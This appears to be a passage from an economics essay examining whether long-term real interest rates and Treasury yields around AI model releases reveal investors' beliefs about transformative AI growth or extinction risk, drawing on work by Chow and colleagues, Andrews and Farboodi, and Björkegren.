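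A saver who takes the risk of extinction seriously may still gain little from spending early. Suppose she has $2 million to last forty years and earns no interest. With no risk of extinction, she would spend $50,000 a year. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity will die out exactly ten years from now, and no danger at other times, her best plan with logarithmic utility is to spend about $54,000 a year for ten years and $48,600 a year after that. Changing her plan is worth about an extra $50 a year to her. At a 50 per cent chance, she should spend $80,000 a year and then $40,000, and the change is worth about $2,800 a year. With so little to gain, a person who took a 10 per cent risk entirely seriously might never change her plans. If most savers behave like her, interest rates will rise less than the Ramsey rule implies.

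Very rich people, whose choices would otherwise have the most weight, may have even less use for extra spending. A commenter on *AGI and the EMH* who trades interest rates for a large hedge fund noted that the very rich save most of any additional wealth. Chow and colleagues suggest that people could borrow to fund AI safety work instead of personal consumption. A reader asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, whether people should do this. He said not until the danger was plainly closer, long-term loans were available and there was something useful to do with the money.

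Some people reject the reasoning behind the loan. They argue that if humanity dies out, it will not matter how anyone managed her money, so a sensible person plans only for the worlds in which she survives. Suppose the borrower in the example pays 50 per cent interest. She gains on Chow and colleagues' account, because she spends $10 now and repays $7.50 on average. But she is $5 poorer in the only world where she can look back on the decision. The strength of this objection depends on whether enjoyment now has value even if nothing comes after it, as most economic models assume. A person who rejects that assumption will save as if the hazard rate were zero, and her fear of extinction will not affect any price.

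The wish to leave money to one's children is a weaker objection. It gives people who expect to die young a reason to keep saving, although some studies find that they save less. Extinction would kill the children too, so people who expect it would lose this reason to save along with the others.

### Betting that long-term rates will rise

An investor can bet on rising rates by short selling, which means borrowing a long-term bond and selling it, hoping to buy it back later at a lower price and return it. For each percentage point that rates rise, a bond's price falls by a percentage roughly equal to its duration, the average wait in years for its payments. Chow and colleagues calculate that if rates rose by 3 points, a fund of inflation-protected bonds with a duration of 20 years would lose 60 per cent of its value, while a fund designed to return three times the opposite of long-term Treasury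 returns would gain 162 per cent. They estimate that such a rise would be worth about $1 trillion to people who had bet on it in the Treasury market alone. They also mention that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly about betting against thirty-year government bonds.

They offer these figures as rough estimates, and the duration rule exaggerates the loss from a large rise in rates. When the rate rises from 2 to 5 per cent, a single payment due in twenty years loses 44 per cent of its value, not the 60 per cent the rule predicts. A commenter on *AGI and the EMH* objected that even the 162 per cent return was unimpressive. Over ten years it is about 10 per cent a year, roughly what shares had earned, and after allowing for the chance of being wrong he put the return at 5 or 6 per cent.

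An investor who shorts long-term bonds gains nothing until other people sell them or demand higher rates. While she waits, she owes interest to whoever lent her the bond, and if rates fall, she has to pay more to buy it back. She could lose money even if AI progresses as fast as she expects. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term Treasury yields fell around major AI model releases, so a short seller would have lost money on average. Maresca reports, in an abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution, that transformative AI slightly lowers yields at every maturity in his model, even when firms adopt it very quickly.

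The table compares the loan and the rate bet after five years, ignoring fees. The borrower takes $100 at 2 per cent, with a single repayment due in twenty years. The short seller sells $100 of bonds that make a single payment in twenty years and earns 2 per cent on the proceeds.

| What happens in the five years | Borrower | Short seller |
|---|---|---|
| Other investors come to expect a hazard rate of 2% a year, and long-term rates rise to 4% | Has spent $100 and owes $149 in year twenty if humanity survives | Gains $28 |
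| Nobody changes their mind, and then everyone dies | Has spent $100 and never repays | Gains nothing |
| There is no catastrophe, and long-term rates fall to 1% | Has spent $100 and still owes $149 in year twenty | Loses $18 |

### Gradual and sudden catastrophes

The rate bet pays only in the first row, where other investors recognise the danger while there is still time to spend the winnings. Yudkowsky argued in the comments on *AGI and the EMH* that this will not happen. He imagined a bond trader who hears that AI may kill everyone but does nothing, because if he bets on it and is right, he dies before the money does him any good, and if he is wrong, he is embarrassed and loses his job. In Yudkowsky's scenario, even the best-informed traders do not trade a week before the end, but take some holiday and spend their savings with their families.

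An investor who foresees something can normally count on other people seeing it later. If she thinks a company will report high profits, she buys its shares now, and when it publishes its accounts, even those who doubted her will pay more for the shares. In Yudkowsky's view, the price of long-term bonds therefore depends on what investors will believe in a few years. But there is never a day when everyone agrees that extinction has happened. He contrasted this with an asteroid, which everyone could agree was approaching before it hit.

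Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that the market would never correct itself if AI killed everyone overnight, but said that anyone who refused the bet for this reason must believe in both a very fast takeover and unusually inefficient markets. Another commenter thought that faster economic growth, along with AI-enabled terrorism or war, was more likely to come first and give traders time to profit.

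Such warnings might lower interest rates instead of raising them, because fear of a survivable catastrophe can lower the yield on safe bonds. One commenter on *AGI and the EMH* expected people to save more and borrow less because fears of war and job loss would dominate for the next ten years. Someone shorting bonds would then lose money even as events supported her view of AI, while the owner of Cowen's put options would probably gain.

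The commenters also disagreed about whether markets reacted late to Covid. American share prices began to fall sharply on 20 February 2020. One reader recalled that her household had discussed stocking up two weeks earlier, and Yudkowsky noted that the programmer Wei Dai had reported very large profits from put options. Others thought the timing reasonable, because 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each recorded ten or more new cases. Either way, investors reacted within weeks of public evidence. Covid differs from extinction by AI, though, because investors could follow published case counts and most of them expected to live. Yudkowsky added that larger price swings were foreseeable, but he knew of nobody who had predicted the path of shares and interest rates through the whole pandemic.

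### Whether a few investors are enough

Chow and colleagues replied to their critics that a price can be right even if most people have never thought about the question, because those who know most have the most to gain by trading. They gave the example of lithium producers, whose shares rose 461 per cent after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, although the government had not disclosed that the bombs used lithium. They also said that some large investors were already thinking about transformative AI, citing Masayoshi Son, who had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the expectation of superintelligence by 2047. They thought the objection that a bet pays only if others come to agree was too broad, since it applies to every bet that a price is wrong.

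This last reply does not fully answer Yudkowsky. A buyer of lithium shares could wait for the companies' profits, whatever other investors thought, but a short seller of bonds who expects extinction gains only if other people change their minds before it happens.

The amount of money needed to move a price also depends on who takes the other side. If only a few investors know about a danger and the rest have no firm opinion, modest sales may move the price a long way. If the rest have heard the argument and reject it, they will buy whatever the pessimists sell. Chow and colleagues put privately held Treasury debt at about $17 trillion, or 170 times the size of Son's fund, which was investing in technology companies and not betting against bonds. A small group could move a market that large by itself only if it had enormous capital or took very large risks with what it had.

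Many professionals with access to that much capital cannot wait long enough. The hedge fund trader who commented on *AGI and the EMH* said that interest rate markets do not price in events more than one or two years ahead, even fully known ones. He also expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to cut short-term rates and buy bonds if speculation about AI pushed long-term rates up far enough to hurt the economy. Another commenter said that nobody at the trading firm Jane Street uses the firm's money for interest rate bets that could last several years. Pension funds hold bonds for decades, but they do so to pay pensions, and a manager who sold the bonds for fear of extinction would gain little personally if she were right.

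Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. In most markets they weaken with time, because investors who keep being right earn more money to trade with and others copy them. But a commenter on the post thought there might be only one or two chances to profit like this before AI changed everything. People who respond to the danger by spending their savings lose influence over prices even sooner, as in the example where the worried group's share of consumption fell from 5 to 3 per cent.

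## The level of long-term real interest rates

In a January 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish took low long-term real interest rates as evidence of what investors expected from AI. The ten-year and thirty-year US real rates both ended 2022 at 1.6 per cent, and the thirty-year rate had been below zero in March of that year. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond with a yield of minus 2.4 per cent. A buyer who held it to maturity would get back about 30 pence of purchasing power for each pound invested.

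Under the Ramsey rule, the prospect of explosive growth and the danger of extinction should each raise real rates. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors gave neither a high probability over the next 30 to 50 years and firmly rejected the idea of transformative AI within ten. They left open whether investors were right. Either transformative AI was a long way off, or real rates were far too low and anyone who recognized this could profit.

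Growth of 30 per cent implies a real rate of 31 per cent only if investors are certain of the boom. They might instead see a 10 per cent chance that growth jumps to 30 per cent at once and stays there for ten years, and a 90 per cent chance of ordinary growth of 1 per cent. A ten-year bond would then lose a little under 10 per cent of its value, because its payment would be worth almost nothing to people made rich by the boom. With impatience at 1 per cent and σ at 1, the ten-year rate would rise from 2 per cent to about 3 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of extinction has nearly the same effect. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors are not confident of either outcome, but weaker evidence that they rule out a modest chance of one.

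The argument is stronger for long bonds, because the probability adds up over more years. Chow and colleagues put a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra into a simple growth model and found that it implied much higher real rates than observed. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050 in her 2020 report and 2040 in a 2022 update. If investors saw a 50 per cent chance of either a boom or extinction well before a thirty-year bond matured, the bond would lose almost half its value and its yield would rise by more than 2 percentage points. A thirty-year yield of 1.6 per cent is hard to reconcile with such a belief.

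### From a forum post to a working paper

The academic draft of November 2023 was more cautious than the post. Chow and colleagues called real rates a promising way to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, and they replaced most of the post's charts with statistical tests. They wrote of forecasting the "arrival" of transformative AI in the 2023 abstract, and its "likelihood" in an abstract dated December 2024, which the blog Climateer Investing (2025) reposted. The paper's title also changed, from one about asset pricing in general to *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

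The 2026 version keeps that title and the central claim that both outcomes would raise rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it shows across countries that medium-term real rates are higher where people expect faster growth and where growth later turns out to be faster. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates.

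### What the growth regressions test

Most earlier studies of real rates took the yields on ordinary bonds and subtracted an estimate of expected inflation based on past inflation. That method goes wrong when inflation is changing fast. In September 2023, for example, US inflation was 3.7 per cent, but professional forecasters expected 2.7 per cent over the following year.

Chow and colleagues measured real rates in two other ways. They used the yields on inflation-linked bonds from the US, Britain, Australia, Canada and ten other countries. For a larger sample, they took ten-year yields on ordinary bonds and subtracted ten-year inflation forecasts from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters in 89 countries. They also subtracted an estimate of default risk, since a yield may be high only because lenders doubt a government will pay. Then they compared these real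 rates with the forecasters' expectations of growth in GDP and consumption over the next ten years.

The table gives the estimated slopes. A slope of 0.5 means that the real rate is half a percentage point higher when forecasters expect growth to be one percentage point higher.

| Comparison | Slope, inflation-linked bonds | Variation explained | Slope, ordinary bonds less forecast inflation | Variation explained |
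|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of rates and expected growth | 0.60 to 0.65 | 21 to 27% | 0.19 | 1% |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.50 to 0.99 | 2 to 6% | 0.23 to 0.42 | 1% |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 to 0.44 | 3 to 5% | 0.28 to 0.33 | 1 to 2% |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 to 0.63 | 3 to 10% | 0.82 to 0.89 | 4 to 8% |

All the slopes are positive, as the theory predicts, and chance alone would rarely produce them. In the Ramsey rule the slope is 1/σ, so the average slope of 0.53 implies a σ of about 1.9. But expected growth explains little of the variation in real rates, less than a tenth in most of the comparisons. Andrews and Farboodi note that earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or even negative relationship.

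The regressions do not show that growth expectations cause the higher rates, because a third factor might affect both. Chow and colleagues planned to address this by examining how rates changed after announcements of valuable new patents, which should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to the bond market. They already cite this test as supporting evidence in the introduction to the 2023 draft, but the section for it is marked "In progress".

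Extinction risk does not appear in any of these regressions, because nobody has a record of how it has changed over time. In the 2023 post, Chow and colleagues said they had found "essentially zero existing empirical evidence on real rates and existential risks". The growth results offer some indirect support for a link. If people save less when they expect to be richer, they are looking ahead, and should also save less when they doubt they will be alive. However, expected growth can also raise rates by leading companies to borrow to build factories, which they would have no reason to do if they expected extinction. The regressions cannot separate these two mechanisms, so even a slope of 1 would not show that a percentage point of extinction risk adds a full point to interest rates.

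### Whether AI growth would act like ordinary growth

The regressions also come from a period of ordinary growth, and growth caused by AI might affect saving differently. Marginal Revolution's objection that growth takes different forms also applies to the difference between more of the same goods and new kinds of goods. If AI only made existing goods much cheaper, people would soon have plenty of them, and an extra dollar would lose most of its value to them. But if AI produced a treatment that added ten healthy years of life for the price of a house, people who expected it would start saving for it, which would push rates down.

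The regressions are evidence against the idea that people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', which would imply a slope of zero. People may still care partly about their relative position, in which case rates would rise less than the Ramsey rule implies.

The possibility of stagnation can hide a fear of extinction as well as an expected boom, unlike new goods or a concern with relative position. Suppose investors see a 10 per cent chance of 30 per cent growth for ten years and a 90 per cent chance of no growth. With impatience at 1 per cent and σ at 1, the ten-year real rate is 2 per cent, the same as if 1 per cent growth were certain. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have not become richer, so the stagnation cases count for more in the price of a ten-year bond. If the 10 per cent chance is instead of extinction within the ten years, the rate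 is 2.1 per cent. An observer who assumed normal growth would see almost no sign of either in the rate.

People might also save more so that they are wealthy when transformative AI arrives. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI takes over human work and the wages go to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share of this automated labour depends on its wealth when the technology is invented, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. When the shares are proportional to wealth and the arrival dates come from published forecasts, one-year interest rates in the model rise to 10–16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without the competition.

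In Maresca's model, a rush to save raises the interest rate far above the return that capital earns in production. That return falls as households accumulate more capital, but they accept this because wealth also gives them a claim on future AI labour.

Real yields have stayed far below 10 per cent. If the model is right, investors either expect transformative AI later than the forecasts imply or don't expect wealth to decide who benefits. Under Maresca's later model, in which AI lowers the safe rate, investors could instead be expecting transformative AI, and rates could be low because of it. Neither result depends on extinction, and fear of it would weaken the competition for wealth because the winners would not live to benefit.

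### Real yields since 2022

Real yields have risen considerably since Chow and colleagues wrote their post. The table gives yields on US inflation-protected bonds (TIPS). Most of the figures for the first half of 2026 come from two yearly summaries by the data site Convextrade, *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026) and *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026). The figures for the start of 2025 follow from the yearly changes in the same summaries.

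| Date | Ten-year real yield | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Start of 2025 | about 2.2% | about 2.5% |
| Start of 2026 | 1.94% | 2.63% |
| 27 February 2026 | 1.72% | 2.43% |
| Mid-May 2026 | 2.07% | 2.73% |
| 23 July 2026 | 2.44% | 2.97% |
| September 2026 | about 2.7% (estimate) | |

The July figure for ten years comes from a Treasury auction and was the highest at any auction of ten-year TIPS since October 2008, according to Enna's *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%* (2026). Axios' *The great rate reset* (2026) reported that the thirty-year yield that day was the highest since the Treasury brought the bond back in 2010.

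The September figure is a rough estimate. The yield on ordinary ten-year Treasury bonds touched 4.92 per cent on 10 September (Fortune, 2026) and reached 5 per cent later that month. In July, the gap between ordinary and inflation-protected yields, called the breakeven inflation rate, was 2.28 percentage points. If the gap was still about that size in September, the ten-year real yield was about 2.7 per cent.

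Nominal ten-year yields had last reached 5 per cent in 2023. Long-run breakeven inflation had barely changed since then, so real yields in 2023 were probably not far below those of September 2026. Real yields fell and rose again between those dates, while AI systems improved greatly.

Real yields had been this high before. In October 2001, when presumably few bond investors were thinking about AI, the Treasury sold thirty-year TIPS at a real yield of 3.465 per cent, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). Matthew Klein noted in his newsletter The Overshoot that real rates also rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, and that they started well above their 2026 level.

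The change in yields across maturities does not look much like fear of AI in the near future. A danger confined to the next decade would raise ten-year yields more than thirty-year yields. Between the end of 2022 and July 2026, the ten-year yield rose by about 0.8 of a percentage point and the thirty-year yield by about 1.4. If extinction risk were the only cause, investors would have to think each year after 2036 had become about twice as dangerous as each year before it. From late February to July 2026, the ten-year yield rose more than the thirty-year yield, by 0.7 of a point compared with 0.5. That would fit a danger in the next decade, but also an ordinary rise in short-term interest rates.

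### War, public debt and investment

Morningstar (2026) found that thirty-year breakeven inflation had stayed near 2.3 per cent for five years, so the whole increase in ordinary yields came from real yields rather than higher expected inflation. The ten-year breakeven rate was lower in July 2026 than in mid-May, when it was 2.52 per cent according to Tipswatch's *This week’s 10-year TIPS auction is going to get interesting* (2026).

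War and tariffs could still have raised real yields indirectly. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that TIPS yields jumped after the US announced its "Liberation Day" tariffs and again after the US-Iran war began. A war in an oil-producing region tends to raise energy prices. TIPS protect their owners against the resulting inflation, but the Federal Reserve may respond by raising its short-term rate faster than inflation, and long-term real yields then rise too.

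This mechanism affects ten-year yields more than thirty-year yields. If investors expected the Federal Reserve to keep its rate 2 percentage points higher for two years, the ten-year yield would rise by about 0.4 percentage points and the thirty-year yield by only 0.13. Investors would have to expect the higher rate to last about eight years for this mechanism to explain the whole rise in the thirty-year yield between late February and July 2026.

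Public borrowing is a more lasting influence. When a government sells more bonds, it may have to offer a higher yield to find buyers. Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS reopening will mark a shift in yields* (September 2025) warned that the US deficit would probably keep growing and push yields up. Axios suggested in July 2026 that investors were mostly demanding a bigger reward for lending.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tried to measure how much of the earlier rise came from such causes. r* is the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. They estimated it daily with four models of bond prices that remove the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds. On average, the estimates rose 116 basis points from their lows in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.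 Most of the increase came between 2021 and 2023, so part of it came before ChatGPT drew investors' attention to AI in November 2022.

Christensen and Rudebusch then listed 52 pieces of news about the US budget, such as election results and official cost estimates, and added up the changes in r* over the three days around each one. The sum was a rise of 23 basis points, about a fifth of the total increase, and could easily be due to chance. r* fell by a similar amount around Federal Reserve meetings, so news about monetary policy does not explain the increase either. It also fell around releases of AI models. They call the increase a puzzle.

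Public debt may affect bond yields more than these figures suggest, because the models remove the extra return on long bonds, and heavy borrowing may raise yields mainly by increasing that return. The ordinary ten-year yield rose a total of 65 basis points around the same budget news. The study also ends before the 2026 rise.

Companies need money to build data centres, and their demand for it could raise interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, made this case in a February 2026 speech that Christensen and Rudebusch quote. He added that households might save less if they expected AI to raise their wages. He also said that he had modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate the year before because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, holds that AI will lower production costs and inflation, which would permit lower rates. If Barr is right,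 AI could account for a large part of the rise in yields even if no investor had considered extinction.

Causes outside the United States are also possible. An extinction risk would raise real rates by about the same amount in every country, because no country would be safe from it, and natural rates do seem to have risen in many countries in the 2020s. But a worldwide fall in saving would have the same effect. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, attributes the long decline in the natural rate before the pandemic mainly to changes in the supply of capital. In his model, the rate rises again if Asian exporters and oil producers hold fewer Western assets.

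### How much extinction risk the yields could contain

Between the end of 2022 and September 2026, the ten-year real yield rose by about 1.1 percentage points. The table shows how much of this rise could come from a greater fear of extinction, depending on the combined effect of all other factors. The table assumes that each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds one percentage point to the yield.

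| Effect of all other causes | Left for extinction risk | Added chance of extinction within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| +1.1 points | 0 | 0% |
| +0.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| +0.5 | 0.6 | 6% |
| 0 | 1.1 | about 10% |
| −1.0 | 2.1 | 19% |

The last row is possible because some influences push rates down. An ageing population saves more, for example, and AI might lower the safe rate if it made most bondholders poorer. The chances in the table would be about twice as large if a point of hazard added only half a point to the yield, as it might if people who feared extinction invested less. The table covers only the change since the end of 2022, so we can't use it to work out how much extinction risk investors already saw then.

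The level of the yield is more useful for ruling out extreme beliefs. If investors saw a 50 per cent chance of extinction within ten years (a hazard rate of 6.7 per cent), the other terms in the Ramsey rule would have to sum to minus 4 per cent to give a ten-year real yield of 2.7 per cent. With impatience at 1 per cent and σ at 1, investors would have to expect their consumption to shrink by 5 per cent a year even if humanity survived. Either few wealthy investors believe extinction is that likely, or most of those who do have not acted on it.

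Smaller risks are much harder to detect. Suppose the real interest rate is 2.7 per cent, impatience accounts for 1 point of it, and investors expect growth of 1.7 per cent a year. If each point of expected growth raises the rate by 0.99 points, the highest slope in the 2023 draft, impatience and growth explain almost all of the rate and leave almost nothing to attribute to extinction risk. With the lowest slope, 0.19, they explain only 1.3 points, and the remaining 1.4 would correspond to a 13 per cent chance of extinction within ten years.

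## Bond yields around AI news

Real interest rates have too many causes for their level to reveal much about fear of extinction, but most of those causes change slowly. Impatience, public debt and the age of the population barely change between the day before a company releases an AI model and the day after. An event study therefore compares yield changes around chosen news dates with changes around other dates. This method can detect only changes in belief, and it works only if other important news doesn't regularly arrive on the same dates.

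Andrews and Farboodi carried out a detailed event study of this kind, focusing on government bonds rather than shares. A better AI model might raise Nvidia's share price simply because investors expect the company to sell more chips. A Treasury bond's payments don't depend on any company's sales, so a change in its price must reflect how investors value future money or how far they trust the government to pay.

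### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The dates run from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and 16 of them are in 2025. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four companies because their models appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's choices between pairs of answers.

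Some people learn about a model before the public does. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before its release. The study therefore uses long windows, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, or from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before to 30 after.

On average, Treasury yields fell around the releases, by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks later. TIPS yields fell too. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. METR did not get access to GPT-4.5 that early, but the timing could still reflect leaks.

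Many of the windows overlap. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, so either release could have caused a fall in yields that week. Andrews and Farboodi therefore treat each day's change in yield as the sum of the effects of all releases whose windows include that day. This separates the effects correctly only if all releases affect yields in the same way, an assumption they acknowledge is imperfect.

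### Whether the fall could be chance

Thirty dates is a small sample, and bond yields also respond to wars, bank failures and inflation reports. To see how often chance would produce such a fall, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real list. This permutation test assumes that companies were equally likely to release their models on any trading day within a given year.

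That assumption fails if one company rushes out a model because a rival has just released one. A second test, the time-shift test, keeps the real dates but slides the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It needs many months of data after the last release, so it leaves out everything after 7 July 2025. It also assumes yields behave similarly throughout the period.

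The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. The figures account for the study's use of 12 series of bond yields, any of which might have moved by chance.

| Releases | Window | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 days each side | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| All 30 | 30 days each side | 13.2% | 15.0% |
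| 17 "faster" releases | 15 days each side | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 17 "faster" releases | 30 days each side | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 "slower" releases | 15 days each side | 97.6% | 100% |
| 13 "slower" releases | 30 days each side | 74.4% | 100% |

Together, the 30 releases give only moderate evidence. A cautious reader would also double the smaller figure, from 3.9 to 7.8 per cent, to allow for the choice between two windows. The evidence is stronger for the 17 releases labelled "faster", where the same correction gives 1.4 per cent.

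### Faster and slower progress

The labels come from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events without betting money. One of its questions is when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, show general skill with robots and do well on tests of knowledge. Andrews and Farboodi counted a release as good news about the speed of AI progress if the median forecast moved closer to the present in the weeks around the release, and as bad news if it moved further away.

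Yields fell around the faster releases and hardly moved around the slower ones. In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the forecast date moved further forward, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). The chance of such a pattern across all the bonds was 0.3 per cent in the shorter window but 44 per cent in the longer one.

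The fall in yields around faster releases persists under several checks. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before the release of GPT-4 and Claude 1, and a banking scare can lower Treasury yields by itself. However, leaving out any single date, including that release, makes little difference. Leaving out some combinations of two or three dates makes the fall statistically insignificant, though yields still fall. At long maturities, the fall also remains significant when Andrews and Farboodi control for economic surprises, share price volatility and the tone of the news, or compare the releases with Federal Reserve meetings and inflation reports instead of random days.

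Yields did not rise around the slower releases, which is odd because bad news about AI should raise yields if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the slower releases were not bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around faster releases and 0.5 points around slower ones, so both kinds were encouraging by that measure. But the probability had passed 95 per cent by the autumn of 2023 and had little room to rise after that, so the averages come almost entirely from the releases of 2022 and 2023.

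### Testing for a change in extinction beliefs

A lower perceived risk of extinction would reduce yields, so it is one possible explanation of the fall. If nothing else changed, the price of an ordinary Treasury bond relative to a TIPS maturing on the same date would stay the same, because the higher survival probability would raise both prices by the same proportion.

Andrews and Farboodi calculated this price ratio for maturities of 2 to 20 years, comparing its value 30 trading days before and after a release. It changed little at short maturities. At maturities of nine years or more, ordinary bonds gained value relative to TIPS. The gain was marginally significant at nine years and more clearly significant at longer maturities. This could mean that investors had come to expect lower inflation in the distant future. Andrews and Farboodi "strongly reject" the idea that changes in the probability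 of a zero discount factor explain everything. That wording seems too confident, because the result is only marginal at some maturities and they report it for only one of the two windows.

Even a clear rejection would still allow a large role for extinction beliefs. Suppose the yield on an ordinary ten-year bond falls by 10 basis points and the yield on the matching TIPS falls by 8. Something other than extinction risk, such as lower expected inflation, has to explain the 2-point difference. The shared 8-point fall could come entirely from a lower fear of extinction, or entirely from something else, such as a lower expected chance of a post-scarcity economy.

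The results for faster and slower releases weaken the test further. Around the slower releases, the gap between ordinary and TIPS yields, which contains the same information as the price ratio, fell at every maturity, often with marginal significance, but overall yields hardly moved. Around the faster releases, the gap rose slightly at short maturities, which could easily be chance, and fell with marginal significance only at the longest ones. For bonds of short and medium maturity, the test therefore gives little reason to rule out extinction beliefs as the sole cause of the fall in overall yields around faster releases.

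The ratio can also move for reasons unrelated to AI or inflation. For example, ordinary Treasury bonds are easier to sell than TIPS, and investors pay extra for that convenience. If they became willing to pay more, the ratio would rise.

### How large a change in belief the fall implies

Andrews and Farboodi infer a change in beliefs from the fall by using forward rates, which are the interest rates investors can fix today for lending between two future dates. They use real forward rates for the period 10 to 20 years ahead, so that the result depends on long-run beliefs rather than on the next few years. These rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points more around the average release than around ordinary dates. The fall was about the same size across those ten years. Greater uncertainty about growth would have lowered the most distant rates more, so in the model it explains almost none of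 the fall.

That leaves growth and the hazard rate. If investors changed only their growth forecasts, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year (with σ at one half). If they changed only the hazard rate, the average release lowered it by 0.098 points a year. Over 30 releases, these declines add up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of hazard. The hazard rate includes both extinction and post-scarcity.

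Because a hazard rate cannot be negative, one that fell by 2.93 points must have started at 2.93 per cent a year or more, unless news at other times was pushing it up. At a constant 2.93 per cent a year, there is a 26 per cent chance that one outcome or the other occurs within ten years.

Such a high starting value is hard to reconcile with the yields of late 2022. The ten-year and thirty-year real yields were both 1.6 per cent, so lending between years ten and thirty also earned about 1.6 per cent a year. If the hazard contributed 2.93 points, the other terms in the Ramsey rule would have to add up to about minus 1.3. With impatience at 1 per cent and σ at one half, investors would have had to expect consumption to shrink by about 1.2 per cent a year for as long as humanity survived and money still mattered.

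The starting hazard could have been lower if other news had raised it between releases. The thirty-year real yield rose by about a percentage point between the end of 2022 and the start of 2026, so something did push yields up at other times. Growth expectations or public borrowing could have caused that rise as easily as fear of AI.

Multiplying by 30 is also doubtful because the windows overlap so much. Thirty 60-day windows contain 1,800 daily changes, but the whole period has only a little over 800 trading days. The windows around Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 share 58 of their 60 days, so the multiplication counts most of that summer's movement at least twice. The figure for an average release avoids this problem, and it requires a starting hazard of only about 0.1 per cent a year.

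### What changed between versions

The first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), released in July 2025, used 15 release dates from 2023 and 2024 and included the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average. In its model, this implied that the yearly hazard fell by 0.132 points per release, or 1.98 points across all 15. Andrews and Farboodi called the two extreme outcomes "doom" and "bliss" and wrote that asset prices offered "no hope" of telling them apart.

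The 2025 version put more emphasis on lower growth, and its abstract suggested that recent releases might have "fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on the economy. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, written for a general audience, said the results could mean investors doubted AI would broadly improve living standards. The 2026 version still includes lower growth as one of several possible explanations, but concludes only that investors seem to take the possibility of large economic effects seriously.

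One result in the first version fits poorly with the idea that releases are important news. If investors learn a lot from a release, yields should move more than usual, upwards after some releases and downwards after others. Andrews and Farboodi found that the movements were no larger than at other times, but were more often downwards. They wrote that they had not expected this. The later version likewise finds no unusual trading volume in Treasury bonds around either kind of release.

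The consistent direction is puzzling because investors who knew that releases tended to lower yields would buy bonds beforehand, making yields fall earlier. The repeated falls therefore suggest that the releases kept surprising investors in the same direction, or that the pattern is partly luck.

Extinction risk could explain repeated surprises even if investors made no mistakes. Each release might have a small chance of revealing something terrifying, so each one that doesn't would slightly reassure investors. If one release in a hundred would raise the yearly hazard by 9.7 percentage points, the other 99 should each lower it by about 0.098 points, the figure in the 2026 version. A run of 30 small falls would then be unsurprising. The same reasoning applies to any rare bad news, so it does not show that investors had extinction in mind.

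### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in these studies are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the company that made them. The developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download, alter and run it. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the event study with 24 closed models and 23 open ones, including releases by Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

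In the 15 trading days before and after a release, the thirty-year Treasury yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points for closed models and rose by 11 to 15 for open ones. The difference is statistically clear, but the rise around open models is less certain, and in some tests it could be chance. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the effect was close to zero. The large cumulative change in beliefs may therefore depend on using a list of releases made up almost entirely of closed models.

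Andrews and Farboodi similarly added 14 dates from Meta and DeepSeek to their original 30. Yields still fell around the faster releases, though the evidence was weaker. Their longer list has about twice as many dates for closed models as for open ones, whereas Björkegren's has nearly equal numbers of each.

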